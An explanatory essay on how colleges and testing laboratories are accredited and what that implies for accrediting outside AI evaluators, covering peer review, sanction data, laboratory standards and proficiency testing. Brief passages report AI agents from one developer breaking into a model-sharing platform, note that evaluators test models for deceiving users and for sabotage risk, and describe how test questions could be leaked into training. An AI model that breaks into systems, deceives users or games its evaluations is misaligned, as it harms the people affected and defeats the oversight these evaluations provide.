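# What accreditation of colleges and laboratories can teach about accrediting AI evaluators

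## What does accreditation vouch for, and who checks the accreditor?

Accreditation is a formal finding by an outside body that an organisation is competent to do a stated kind of work, such as teaching, testing or certifying. An American college needs it before its students can receive federal aid. Testing laboratories seek it so that customers and regulators, often abroad, will accept their measurements without repeating them. The idea has recently reached artificial intelligence, where a growing number of outside organisations, called AI evaluators, test AI systems or audit the safety practices of the companies that build them (developers). CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as a new class of professionals whom policymakers increasingly turn to. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports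 that California has passed a bill, SB 813, under which the state will approve independent AI auditors by 2028.

Suppose a hospital group is considering buying an AI system that summarises patients' records for doctors. The seller provides a report in which an outside firm concludes that the system is acceptably safe. The hospital's managers need to know whether the firm could have found a serious fault and would have reported it. They cannot tell from the report, and neither could a regulator who had many like it. A reader could judge the firm's skill only by knowing about as much about testing AI as the firm does, and its independence only by knowing who paid, who chose the tests and who could hold back a bad result.

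People who sell this work see the same difficulty. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, says of clients, "They can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work." According to Fathom, large companies simply call one of a handful of well-known names. Both sources have a stake in the matter, since Fathom sponsored SB 813 and Brown's firm would presumably gain from accreditation that weaker rivals lacked. But there is other evidence of confusion. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a study for the civil-liberties group the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, so a buyer may not even know what kind of work a report is based on.

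### The basic terms

In the hospital's case, the firm carried out an *evaluation*. It gave the system, say, 2,000 old records, asked doctors to read the summaries and counted those that left out an allergy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. It uses *verification* only for checking whether a particular claim is true, for instance that the seller never trained the system on patients' data. It defines an *audit* as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party.

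If the firm then issues a statement that the system meets a published standard for medical software, that is *certification*. Certification can apply to a product, a person or a management system. In *accreditation*, an accreditor reads the firm's procedures, questions its staff, watches a test and decides whether the firm itself is competent to evaluate or certify software of this kind. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of testing and certification, defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that a body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities.

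*Recognition* is one step further up. The health ministry might decide to rely on reports from any firm this accreditor has accredited. It would then have recognised the accreditor without having looked at the firm or the software. A *licence* is permission, usually from a government, that the firm legally needs to offer its service. *Registration* is an entry on an official list, and it may show only that the firm filled in a form and paid a fee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill before its passage, distinguishes the registration of AI auditors from designation as an independent verification organization (IVO). That title is for auditors with demonstrated expertise in judging whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. This designation is close to accreditation, with the state acting as accreditor.

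Federal college rules confusingly use "recognition" in two senses. The eCFR (2024), the government's online edition of its regulations, defines accreditation as "the status of public recognition" that an accreditor grants to a college. It defines recognition itself as the Education Department's determination that the accreditor meets federal criteria and applies them effectively.

An accreditor vouches only for a firm's ability to do a listed set of tasks, known as the scope of accreditation. Accreditation for testing summaries of records does not show that a firm can tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The accreditor assesses the firm's general ability rather than each report, so any particular report may still be wrong. ISO/IEC notes that an attestation is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

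An evaluator can be a separate company and still not be a third party. ISO/IEC distinguishes impartiality (objectivity about the outcome) from independence (freedom from another organisation's control). A consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, just as the company's own staff would be. Whether an AI evaluator counts as a third party therefore depends largely on its contract. Bogen asks whether the developer controls which systems the evaluator examines, what questions it may ask and whether anyone else learns the answers.

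### Three chains

Colleges, laboratories and AI evaluators all judge something for people who cannot easily judge it themselves, but the layers of oversight above them differ a good deal.

| | US colleges | Testing laboratories | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people want to know about | A student's learning | A sample, such as drinking water | An AI model, or its developer's safety practices |
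| Who judges it | A college, which grades | A laboratory, which measures | An AI evaluator, which tests or audits |
| Who judges the judge | An accreditor, through peer review | An accreditor, against international standards | Under construction; California is to designate expert auditors |
| Who checks the accreditor | The US Department of Education | Other accreditors | Nothing settled; researchers have proposed an "auditor of auditors" |

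The US government does not accredit colleges. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Overview of Accreditation in the United States*, private associations accredit them through peer review, in which people from similar institutions assess a college. The Department only recognises the associations it finds reliable. This recognition matters because students can generally get federal grants and loans only at a college accredited by a recognised body. *About Accreditation*, from ASPA, an association of specialised accreditors, notes that an accreditor may also operate without recognition, but its approval then does not give students access to that aid.

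The U.S. Department of Education reviews every recognised accreditor at least once every five years, according to its *Federal Recognition Process for Accrediting Agencies*. Department staff and an advisory committee make recommendations, and a senior official decides. Under the 2024 rules, a new accreditor generally needed two years of accrediting experience before seeking recognition. Accreditors that act as gatekeepers to student aid normally had to give members of the public at least one in seven seats on their decision-making bodies. The Department has since finalised an overhaul. Blake (2026), in *Trump Finalizes Accreditation Overhaul, Raising Concerns of Politicized Oversight*, reports that it includes new standards for intellectual diversity. A new administration can therefore change what every recognised accreditor must look for.

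In testing, accreditors assess one another, with no single government at the top. Accreditors also assess laboratories, inspectors and certifiers against internationally agreed standards, according to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). *The accreditation network*, from the Swiss government agency SECO, explains that accreditors that pass a peer evaluation enter a mutual recognition agreement. The signatories then treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, so a laboratory need not repeat its tests for each country. The American accreditor ANAB relies on such peer assessments to show that it meets ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, according to its *International Recognition*. Many accreditors join through regional groups, and a world body, Global Accreditation Cooperation, evaluates those groups. It took over from the IAF and its sister association for laboratories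 on 1 January 2026, and ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* puts its membership at 159.

AI evaluators already exist, but the bodies that would accredit them and check the accreditors are mostly still proposals. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors of the most capable systems. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme, using standards approved by the government, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which polices American financial auditors. Several members of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI and might come under such a scheme, so they have inside knowledge but also a stake in its terms.

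### Grader and measurer

An evaluator that reports that a model completed 30 of 100 hacking tasks has made a measurement, as a laboratory does. One can ask whether another team would get the same number from the same model, and how large the error might be. If the evaluator goes on to conclude that the risk is acceptable, it is grading. Like a college examiner, it judges performance against a standard, and quite often it has helped to write the test. "A hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good," Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence organises evaluations for clients, told Fathom. One client, a carmaker, worried that an AI navigation aid would distract drivers. No benchmark covered that risk, so her team had to devise a test.

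Laboratory accreditation is the better guide to whether an evaluator's numbers deserve trust, while the experience of college accreditation, much of it bad, is more relevant to deciding how much danger is too much. A laboratory can demonstrate its competence by testing a sample whose composition the organiser of the check already knows. No such sample exists for a good history essay, and college accreditors rely on the judgement of academics from other institutions. They also allow for each college's mission: the 2024 federal rules let the standard for student achievement differ between institutions. The comparison with colleges is imperfect, though, because a college grades students it has taught, whereas an outside evaluator did not build the model it tests.

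### Who evaluates AI today

The research organisations METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research are among the best-known evaluators. They test advanced models for dangerous abilities and for tendencies such as deceiving users. METR has also reviewed the reasoning in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In 2026 METR investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies bill for model use, and it ran on credits that OpenAI had paid for, according to Stan.

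Commercial firms mostly work for businesses that want to use AI in a particular product or service. Some attack a system to find where it fails, or score it on a benchmark, as Fathom describes. Others bring in doctors, hiring managers or insurance adjusters to judge whether it would perform reliably in their field, and others sell platforms on which clients run their own tests. Governments have set up safety institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These two have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then addressed. Developers have occasionally tested each other's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

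Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside evaluation of AI models as it stood in December 2025 and found it limited. Most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user. They examined models far more often than the organisations that built them, and usually only once, although developers kept changing their systems afterwards. Contracts were confidential and varied from case to case. In the documents that accompany a new model, developers sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Accreditation would not help readers in those cases, because they could not look up the credentials of an unnamed firm.

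### What another layer of checking adds

Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN told Fathom that accreditors oversee the auditors and make sure everyone follows the right rules. The hospital's managers might fairly ask who oversees the accreditor.

The extra layer does save work. If 200 hospitals each had to vet 30 firms, they would carry out 6,000 inquiries. An accreditor carries out 30, and each hospital then has only the accreditor to assess. The accreditor can also inspect internal records, watch staff at work, compare rival firms side by side and withdraw its approval, which no buyer could do. But its mistakes affect every hospital that relies on it. A hospital that misjudges one firm may buy one bad system, whereas a lax accreditor endorses every weak firm on its list to hospitals that no longer check firms themselves.

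The last accreditor in the chain also needs a source of authority. ISO/IEC lists government, public authorities, contracts, market acceptance and the owners of a certification scheme as possible sources. These explain why people accept an accreditor's judgments, but they aren't evidence that the judgments are good. College accreditation ultimately rests on a government department, whose criteria can change with an election. Laboratory accreditors examine one another, and each knows that those it examines may later examine it. Outside checks keep this system honest, to the extent that anything does. One such check is whether a laboratory correctly measures the lead in a water sample when the amount is already known.

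So far, there is little opportunity to check AI evaluations against results. It remains notoriously hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Where nobody can tell good evaluations from bad ones by their results, an accreditor has to rely on qualifications, paperwork and conduct, and whoever oversees the accreditor has to rely on much the same things, less directly. Having accreditors check one another, as they do for laboratories, would also require several accreditors with enough skill in AI to catch one another's errors. California has taken the quicker course of giving the job to the state.

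## How do accreditors review a college, and does peer review find the bad ones?

In the late nineteenth century, American colleges began to form regional associations and examine one another. The federal government later used the associations' verdicts to decide which colleges' students could receive aid. Researchers have since compared those verdicts with how the colleges' students fared.

### From self-study to verdict

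Suppose a public college's accreditation is about to expire, and only 22 percent of its full-time students finish a four-year degree within six years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes what happens next in *Higher Education* (2014). The details vary between accreditors, but the steps follow much the same order.

The college first writes a self-study, an account of its own performance against the accreditor's standards. Federal law lists ten areas that the standards must cover, including student achievement, curricula, teaching staff, finances and the handling of complaints. The imaginary college might explain that many of its students have jobs and describe a tutoring scheme it started last year.

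The accreditor then picks a team of volunteers, generally from other member colleges. They read the self-study and visit the campus to check that the study is accurate. A finance director from another college might go through the budget while a dean asks teachers how they know students are learning. The team writes a confidential report and recommends a decision.

A board, often called a commission, makes that decision and includes representatives of member colleges and the public. It can renew accreditation for the full term or a shorter one, attach conditions, or ask for regular reports. If the college has failed a standard, the commission can impose a sanction. Among regional accreditors, a warning means the college has missed at least one standard, and probation signals more serious concern. A show-cause order requires the college to argue why it should keep its accreditation. As a last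 resort, the commission can terminate the college's accreditation.

The college can appeal. If its accreditation is renewed, the next full review may come anywhere from a few years to ten years later. Under new federal rules that take effect in July 2027, a college may normally remain in breach of a standard for no more than three years, according to ACE's *The U.S. Department of Education’s Proposal on Accreditation* (2026), a summary by an association of colleges.

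Students see little of this beyond whether a college is accredited or on probation, so a college that barely passed looks much like one that passed easily. An official quoted in the Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), the draft of the new rules, complained that accreditors give "pass-fail grades which provide very little useful information". The Department expects competing accreditors to offer finer ratings. One study it cites in support found that restaurants improved when customers could see hygiene grades. That is a good argument for publishing more detail but a weaker one for competition, because county inspectors gave the grades and restaurants could not choose their inspectors.

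### How private associations became gatekeepers

The United States has no education ministry, and the Department of Education's *History and Context of Accreditation in the United States* explains that accreditation arose to secure a basic level of quality without one. It also helped colleges decide which other colleges' course credits to accept. After the Second World War, the first GI Bill paid for veterans to study, and some of the new colleges that opened to teach them were of dubious quality. When Congress renewed the benefit for Korean War veterans in 1952, it therefore relied on the existing system of peer review, according to the Wikipedia article *Regional accreditation*.

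The Higher Education Act of 1965 created the main programmes of student aid, which also depend on accreditation. By 2013 these programmes were paying out more than $136 billion a year. Colleges had devised accreditation to help one another improve, but it had become a safeguard for public money.

Congress has been inconsistent about what it wants from accreditors. Student Defense's *Putting Taxpayers and Students First* recounts that a 1991 Senate report urged the Department to make accreditors publish uniform standards for completion, job placement and loan default. The following year, Congress added a new focus on student outcomes. But the law also prohibits the Department from prescribing how accreditors judge student achievement, so the Department must decide whether an accreditor's standards are effective without dictating what they contain.

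The Department of Education recognizes accreditors under Part 602 of Title 34 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Much as in a college review, the accreditor evaluates itself and Department staff make a site visit. The National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI) advises on recognition and meets in public. The House, the Senate and the Department each appoint six of its 18 members. An accreditor can appeal the Department's decision to the Secretary of Education. GAO found that the Department did not consistently use accreditors' sanction records in these decisions, although those records are the most obvious evidence of what an accreditor does when it finds a problem.

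### Which colleges accreditors punish

GAO examined the sanctions that accreditors reported from October 2009 to March 2014. Accreditors issued at least 984 sanctions against 621 colleges, about 8 percent of their members. They put 328 colleges on probation and terminated the accreditation of 66, less than 1 percent of members. Two accreditors sanctioned fewer than 2 percent of their members, while another sanctioned 41 percent.

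A low termination rate doesn't necessarily mean that accreditors are failing, since most colleges may be adequate and accreditors say they reject new applicants that fall short. GAO therefore also checked whether the colleges with the worst student outcomes were the most likely to face probation or termination. It combined several outcome measures into one indicator and compared the bottom quarter of colleges with the top quarter. On average, accreditors were no more likely to act against colleges in the bottom quarter than those in the top.

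GAO then compared colleges near the extremes of each measure. It did this separately for regional accreditors, whose members were nearly all public or nonprofit colleges, and for national accreditors, whose members were mostly for-profit colleges.

| Were colleges that did worse on this measure more likely to face probation or termination? | All accreditors | Regional | National |
|---|---|---|---|
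| Graduation rate | No | Yes | No |
| Dropout rate | No | Yes | No |
| Students returning for a second year | No | Yes | No |
| Former students defaulting on loans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Former students with loan payments on hold | No | No | No |
| The college's financial health | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So the widely quoted average hides a large difference between regional and national accreditors. Regional accreditors did respond to weak results, which is surprising because they typically let each college define its own academic standards, while national accreditors often set numerical ones. A small sample probably doesn't explain the national accreditors' poor showing, since they put more colleges on probation than the regional ones did. The result also held when GAO allowed for differences in students' income, race, age and part-time study. But national accreditors may have been watching something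 else, such as job placement, which the federal data did not include.

Accreditors of both kinds were better at spotting financial trouble than academic problems. They told GAO that academic quality has few agreed indicators, whereas they can judge a college's finances from its audited accounts. One national accreditor employed a full-time financial analyst. In fiscal year 2012, accreditors cited financial problems in 62 percent of terminations and 58 percent of probations.

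The Center for American Progress (2016), a think tank critical of accreditors, studied ten of them and also found very uneven treatment. It reported that national accreditors had sanctioned 14 percent of their colleges and regional accreditors 4 percent, while GAO had put both at about 8 percent. Much of the difference is probably because the think tank counted only serious sanctions, whereas GAO included warnings, which regional accreditors favoured.

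### What peers are good for

Defenders of peer review argue that it takes an academic to judge a college. The official graduation rate, for example, leaves out part-time and returning students, who make up much of the enrolment at community colleges. An experienced dean would know this and ask for better figures. The regional accreditors' record gives this argument some support, since they acted more often against colleges with poor results than against others, without relying on a fixed threshold. But national accreditors use peer reviewers too, and their sanctions showed no such pattern. GAO also had no group of colleges reviewed by outsiders to compare with those reviewed by peers.

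A second argument for peer review is that it protects academic freedom. If officials wrote the standards and carried out the visits, a government could use them to control what colleges teach. Peer reviewers are supposed to judge a college against its own mission, which *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States* (Hegji, 2024) lists among the duties of recognised accreditors. Data on sanctions cannot test this argument, because they would not show any interference that peer review prevented. The argument does limit what anyone should ask of accreditors. *When Accreditation Becomes Everything, It Stops Being Accreditation* (Paydar, 2026) compares widening their task to asking a plumber to inspect the wiring.

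Until now, federal rules have required accreditors of whole colleges to include academics and administrators among their evaluators and decision-makers. The Department of Education proposed to require only competent, trained people instead, and it made "no substantive changes" to its draft before issuing the final version, according to Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*. Blake reports that dozens of higher education groups had argued that the rules could squash peer review. Accreditors may still choose academics, so the effect will depend on whether they do.

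Accreditors also say they would rather help a weak college improve than punish it. The outcomes of probation fit that account, but they fit leniency equally well. The Center for American Progress (2018) followed colleges on probation between 2010 and 2015. Of those whose fate was known, 34 of the 188 under national accreditors lost their accreditation, as did 7 of the 99 under regional accreditors. At ACICS, which accredited the now-defunct Corinthian Colleges, 4 of 72 lost it. Some of the colleges that kept their accreditation presumably fixed their problems, but the counts don't show how many.

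Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Accreditor Practices on Student Outcomes* looked for improvement more directly. It followed about 2,500 colleges from 2014 to 2023, as the seven formerly regional accreditors began to publish data on student outcomes or compare each college with similar ones. It checked whether results improved more at colleges whose accreditor had made such a change than at colleges whose accreditor had not yet. It found modest, short-lived improvements in retention and loan default at four-year colleges, and some evidence of better graduation rates at two-year colleges. Using more of these practices, or using them for longer, did not appear to strengthen the effect.

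Those results concern the use of data, not peer review as a whole. The sample also included only colleges that had kept their accreditation throughout the decade. If better data had helped accreditors identify and remove the worst colleges, the study would have missed it.

### Why peers might go easy

The reviewers and many of the judges are people who run colleges themselves. Member colleges also fund the accreditors, and most stay with the same one indefinitely, according to Ithaka S+R's *Regional Accreditation Standards*. A dean who recommends probation for a neighbouring college may later find someone from that college on the team that visits her own. She may also sympathise with colleagues struggling with problems she knows well. Nicholas Kent, the Education Department's chief higher education official, went further, telling reporters in a statement quoted by Blake that accreditors had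 "effectively served as a cartel to protect their interests".

Terminations are rare, which is consistent with his charge. But a reviewer with no friends at the college would also hesitate, because sanctions do damage. *Student enrollment falls at colleges and universities that are placed on probation*, an article in The Conversation, describes its author's study of 847 southern colleges over 13 years, which found enrolment 5 to 10 percent lower in the second to fourth years after a warning or probation. Termination is far worse because it cuts off federal aid. One accreditor's representative told GAO that policymakers think there are too few terminations, but that the public in the affected region may be outraged when one happens.

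A researcher could separate favouritism from caution by comparing reviewers who will soon face review themselves with reviewers who won't. None of these studies did that, so reciprocity is a plausible explanation for leniency that the sanction figures do not establish.

Better evidence supports the complaint that accreditors attend to process more than results. The regional accreditors once agreed to specially review four-year colleges with graduation rates of 25 percent or less and two-year colleges with rates of 15 percent or less. These cutoffs were about half the national average, and the imaginary college would have been on the list. The accreditors examined the reasons for the low rates and what the colleges were doing about them. According to the Center for American Progress (2018), the review led to no immediate sanctions.

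Stig Leschly and Yazmin Guzman studied nearly 32,000 actions that accreditors took between 2012 and 2021. Fewer than 3 percent concerned student outcomes, Cooper reports in *Accreditors rarely enforce student outcomes standards at colleges*. That share is small, but we can't tell from it how many poor colleges accreditors missed, because accreditors have no reason to act on student outcomes when a college's results are good. And GAO found that academic quality was the most common reason regional accreditors imposed probation or termination in 2012.

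Accreditors have started to pay more attention to results. The Middle States Commission, one of the former regional accreditors, requested 81 follow-up reports on student achievement in 2023, according to Ithaka S+R. In 2025 the Higher Learning Commission added retention and graduation rates to the indicators it uses to spot colleges at risk. The new federal rules go further and require accreditors to set minimum expectations for student success and to look at exam results, completion rates, and graduates' earnings compared with the cost of the course, according to ACE. It is too early to know whether colleges that fall below the minimum will lose anything.

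On this evidence, peer review is fairly good at finding colleges that are short of money but unreliable at finding those that teach badly. Some reformers would stop existing accreditors from judging academic quality. A later GAO report describes four approaches that would create new bodies to set academic standards. That might end favouritism, but the new bodies would still have to decide what counts as good teaching.

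### Europe's register

In Europe, agencies that review universities can themselves be judged against common standards. An agency that wants to join the European Quality Assurance Register (EQAR) must show in an independent review that it substantially complies with them. EQAR's Register Committee then decides whether to admit it. ENQA, the association of such agencies, coordinates most of the reviews, and its own members must pass one too, according to ENQA.

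For example, the committee found that AEQES, an agency in French-speaking Belgium, only partly met the standard on resources but complied substantially with the standards as a whole. It accepted the agency, told it to resolve the shortage as soon as possible, and asked for reports where required. EQAR made the registration valid for five years from the date of the review report. Between renewals, EQAR monitors agencies and can carry out targeted reviews. It is due to move to revised standards in 2027.

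American accreditors also need renewal at least every five years. The advantage of the European system is that everyone can compare agencies against the same published standards, whereas each American accreditor writes its own within the areas set by law. Some reciprocity remains in Europe, though, because an association of agencies organises most of their reviews, much as associations of colleges review colleges.

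Compliance is also mostly evidence that an agency's procedures are sound. AEQES could have had ample staff and still overlooked a failing university. Checking for such misses would require comparing its verdicts with students' results, as GAO did for accreditors in the United States.

### Peer review in a small field

Suppose an accreditor used peer review to assess an AI evaluator that tests whether models can hack into computer networks. The evaluator would write a self-study explaining its methods. Three specialists from other organisations would read it, question the staff and watch a test. They might notice that the evaluator gave the model too little time or left out a tool that a real attacker would use. An accreditor's permanent staff could easily miss such flaws, so expertise is at least as strong a reason for peer review here as it is for colleges.

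The three specialists would be hard to find. According to GAO, the seven regional college accreditors had 3,134 members, or roughly 450 each. If an accreditor picked three colleges at random to review another, the chance of picking one that the college had itself just reviewed would be under 1 percent. With only ten qualified AI evaluators, the chance would be one in three. Accreditors can forbid such swaps, but if they also exclude competitors, former employers and anyone who has recently worked with the evaluator, there may be no one left among the nine possible reviewers.

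Peer reviewers of AI evaluators could be biased in either direction. They may be too harsh if their firm is bidding for the same developer's contract, or too lenient if they expect the evaluator to review their own firm later. Former colleagues may trust a method because they helped to invent it. Peer review also creates a secrecy problem that hardly arises with colleges. A visiting dean can read every syllabus without doing harm, but an AI evaluator's unpublished test questions lose much of their value if a developer gets them and trains a model on the answers, and the reviewers' own firms may work for that developer.

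The college record suggests that peer reviewers could probably tell whether an AI evaluator was solvent, kept proper records and had enough staff. They may find it harder to judge whether its tests would reveal a dangerous ability, because that is more like judging whether a college teaches well, which accreditors have struggled to do. An accreditor that relied on peer visits might therefore approve well-run evaluators whose tests were poor.

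An accreditor of AI evaluators could reduce conflicts of interest by recruiting reviewers from neighbouring fields. A statistician can check whether a result might be due to chance, and a network security specialist can judge whether a hacking task is realistic, and neither has to work for a rival evaluator. Full-time assessors could examine contracts and finances, as the college accreditor's financial analyst does. That would leave a few questions that only another AI evaluator could answer, such as whether the testers had drawn out the model's full ability. The accreditor could put those questions to several rivals separately, and require each to answer in writing and disclose its ties to the firm under review.

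## How does a laboratory show that its results can be trusted?

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water is much easier to check than a college, because someone can send it water containing a known amount of lead and compare its result with that amount. Laboratory accreditors still spend much of their time on staff, equipment and records, and inspectors who check the accreditors' work sometimes find serious faults that the accreditors missed.

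### What the standard demands

Accreditors assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). The standard covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation, and applies to laboratories of any size. Suppose a town sends a bottle of tap water to a small laboratory, which reports 48 micrograms of lead per litre, just under the legal limit of 50. The standard covers nearly everything that happens between the bottle's arrival and the report.

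If the local water company is a laboratory's biggest customer, the laboratory must treat that as a risk to its impartiality and show how it keeps the company from influencing results. It must also decide what skills its analysts need and keep evidence that they have them, such as a comparison of one analyst's results with another's.

The laboratory must validate its method, which means showing by experiment that the method suits its purpose. For example, it might add known amounts of lead to tap water, check that the method detects nearly all of the lead, and then test whether iron in the water distorts the reading. A laboratory that adopts a published standard method has less to do but must still verify that it can perform the method properly.

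The instrument produces only an electrical signal. To turn the signal into a concentration, the analyst compares it with the signals from solutions of known concentration. The laboratory must be able to show how it knows those concentrations. It does this through *traceability*, a documented chain of calibrations that links the solutions to an accepted reference, often one kept by a national measurement institute.

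Each link adds some error, and so does the analyst's own work. ISO/IEC therefore requires the laboratory to evaluate its *measurement uncertainty*, the range within which the true value plausibly lies. The town can be confident that its water is legal if the result is 48 ± 1, but not if it is 48 ± 5, because the true value could then well be 52, above the legal limit. A laboratory that declares a pass or a fail must also say how it treats borderline cases like this one.

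Finally, the laboratory must record who did the test, which instrument they used and what the raw readings were, so that someone could reconstruct it. LIMSWiki's *ISO/IEC 17025* also lists clauses on reviewing contracts, sampling and handling items before the test, since even a perfect measurement is useless if the laboratory tested the wrong item.

The standard requires a method fit for its intended use, but leaves it to the customer or a regulator to specify how accurate a lead measurement must be for that use. Two laboratories may both be accredited even if one can measure lead to within 1 microgram and the other only to within 5.

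### Scope

The small laboratory's scope of accreditation might list "lead in drinking water, 1 to 200 micrograms per litre" and name the method. That would not cover mercury in the same water, or lead in soil, which the analyst would first have to dissolve in acid. A laboratory may perform tests outside its scope, but it may not present the results as accredited. So a customer who sees an accreditor's logo on a laboratory's website still has to check the scope.

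Accreditors can have scopes too. A notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, approved the accreditor COLA to accredit medical laboratories in two more specialties, clinical cytogenetics (the study of chromosomes) and radiobioassay. Before that, the federal government would not have accepted COLA's approval of a laboratory's chromosome tests, even if COLA was good at judging blood tests.

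### What an assessor does

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17011, sets requirements for accreditors. An accreditor must not sell consultancy to the laboratories it accredits or compete with them by offering the same tests. Its assessors must understand the techniques they judge, and they must not decide whether to accredit a laboratory they assessed. The accreditor must renew each accreditation at least every five years and visit each laboratory at least every two.

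On a visit to the small laboratory, an assessor might pick a lead test report from three months ago and work backwards, checking whether the analyst was authorised to use the method on that date, when the balance used to weigh the reference material was last calibrated, and whether the raw readings give 48. The assessor then watches an analyst test a sample from start to finish and asks why she does each step. Watching can reveal things that records don't, such as that she skips a rinse the written procedure requires between samples.

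Analysts are likely to be more careful while someone watches them, and a laboratory that knows the date of a visit can tidy up beforehand. GAO's *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006), an investigation of American medical laboratories, found that most inspecting organisations announced all their inspections, so the results might not reflect everyday practice. Two organisations that generally inspect hospital laboratories switched to unannounced visits that year. Unannounced visits are harder to make at a doctor's surgery, where the laboratory may keep irregular hours.

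### Accreditors evaluating accreditors

For many years, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the mutual recognition agreement between laboratory accreditors. In 2019, ILAC and its sister body for certification agreed to create a single organisation, according to *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026), a letter from the Australian accreditor NATA. When Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced them in January 2026, it launched its own Multilateral Recognition Arrangement, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026).

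The new body's remit includes laboratories, certifiers, inspectors, biobanks and the organisations that run proficiency tests, according to *Global ACI*, a page from BIPM, the international bureau responsible for units of measurement. Even the people who prepare the bottles of water with a known lead content can therefore be accredited. NATA also advises regulators on how to refer to the new body in their rules, many of which presumably still name ILAC.

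To join such an arrangement, an accreditor must let a team from other accreditors examine it. The team reads its files and interviews its staff, much as an assessor does at a laboratory. It also accompanies the accreditor's assessors on a laboratory visit to watch how they observe analysts at work. Existing signatories then decide whether to accept the accreditor, and they re-evaluate it, usually every four years.

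These evaluators have the same reasons to be lenient as a dean who visits a neighbouring college, and few outsiders could tell if they were. Their work is easier than the dean's in one respect, because everyone applies the same two standards.

### A proficiency test, step by step

In a proficiency test, an organiser prepares a large batch of water containing lead, checks that every bottle is alike and sends one to each of, say, 80 laboratories. Each laboratory measures its bottle and reports a number. The organiser then converts the number into a z-score:

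z = (laboratory result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the test

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the true amount. The standard deviation represents the spread the organiser considers acceptable between competent laboratories. By the usual convention, a z-score within 2 of zero is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 away is questionable, and one 3 or more away is unsatisfactory. If the assigned value is 50 and the standard deviation is 4, three laboratories might score as follows.

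| Result | Calculation | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | (47 − 50) / 4 | −0.75 | Satisfactory |
| 59 | (59 − 50) / 4 | 2.25 | Questionable |
| 63 | (63 − 50) / 4 | 3.25 | Unsatisfactory |

A questionable score is a reason to look for a problem, but it doesn't prove there is one. If a competent laboratory's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, it will score beyond 2 in either direction in about 5 percent of tests and beyond 3 in about 0.3 percent. A laboratory that measures 20 substances should therefore expect about one questionable score per round by chance. Two or three questionable scores in a row for the same substance, all on the high side, would be much more worrying.

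The verdict also depends on the organiser's choices. If the organiser had chosen a standard deviation of 6, the laboratory that reported 59 would have scored 1.5 and passed. The organiser also chooses the source of the assigned value, which can be the amount of lead added to the sample, a reference laboratory's result, or the average of the participants' results. An average costs little to obtain and is usually close, but if most laboratories use a method that reads 10 percent high, the average will be high too, and the few laboratories with correct results will get the worst scores.

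American medical laboratories face legal consequences for a bad score in proficiency testing. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) amid concern about errors in reading smear tests for cervical cancer. The law requires laboratories that perform anything beyond the simplest tests to take part in proficiency testing. About 36,000 laboratories had to enrol as of January 2020, according to the Federal Register (2022). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that administers CLIA, publishes a list of the most common serious faults. In 2024, it recorded 738 laboratories, 4.39 percent of those it counted, as having failed to participate successfully in proficiency testing.

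Proficiency scores are especially useful because they can be compared across laboratories that different bodies inspect. GAO relied on them because each organisation defined a serious problem differently, which made the inspection findings impossible to compare. CMS had pointed out that the share of laboratories with no failures rose from about 88 percent in 1998 to about 93 percent in 2003. GAO broke the figures down and found that failures had increased among laboratories inspected by the College of American Pathologists, most of them in hospitals, from 4.1 percent in 1999 to 6.8 percent in 2003. It added that the improvement at doctors' surgeries might be misleading, because many of them had dropped out of inspection.

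GAO also criticised CMS for requiring only three rounds of testing a year. The law called for four unless there was a technical reason for fewer. CMS replied that three were appropriate. Either way, the testing would be of little use if laboratories treated the test samples differently from patients' samples.

### When laboratories do not know it is a test

A laboratory is supposed to test a proficiency sample just as it would a patient's. In most programmes, though, the staff know which sample it is, so they can give it to the best analyst, run it three times and report the average, or send it to another laboratory to compare answers. CMS's *State Operations Manual* (2025) has a separate section on penalties for sending the sample to another laboratory, which include suspending or revoking the laboratory's certificate.

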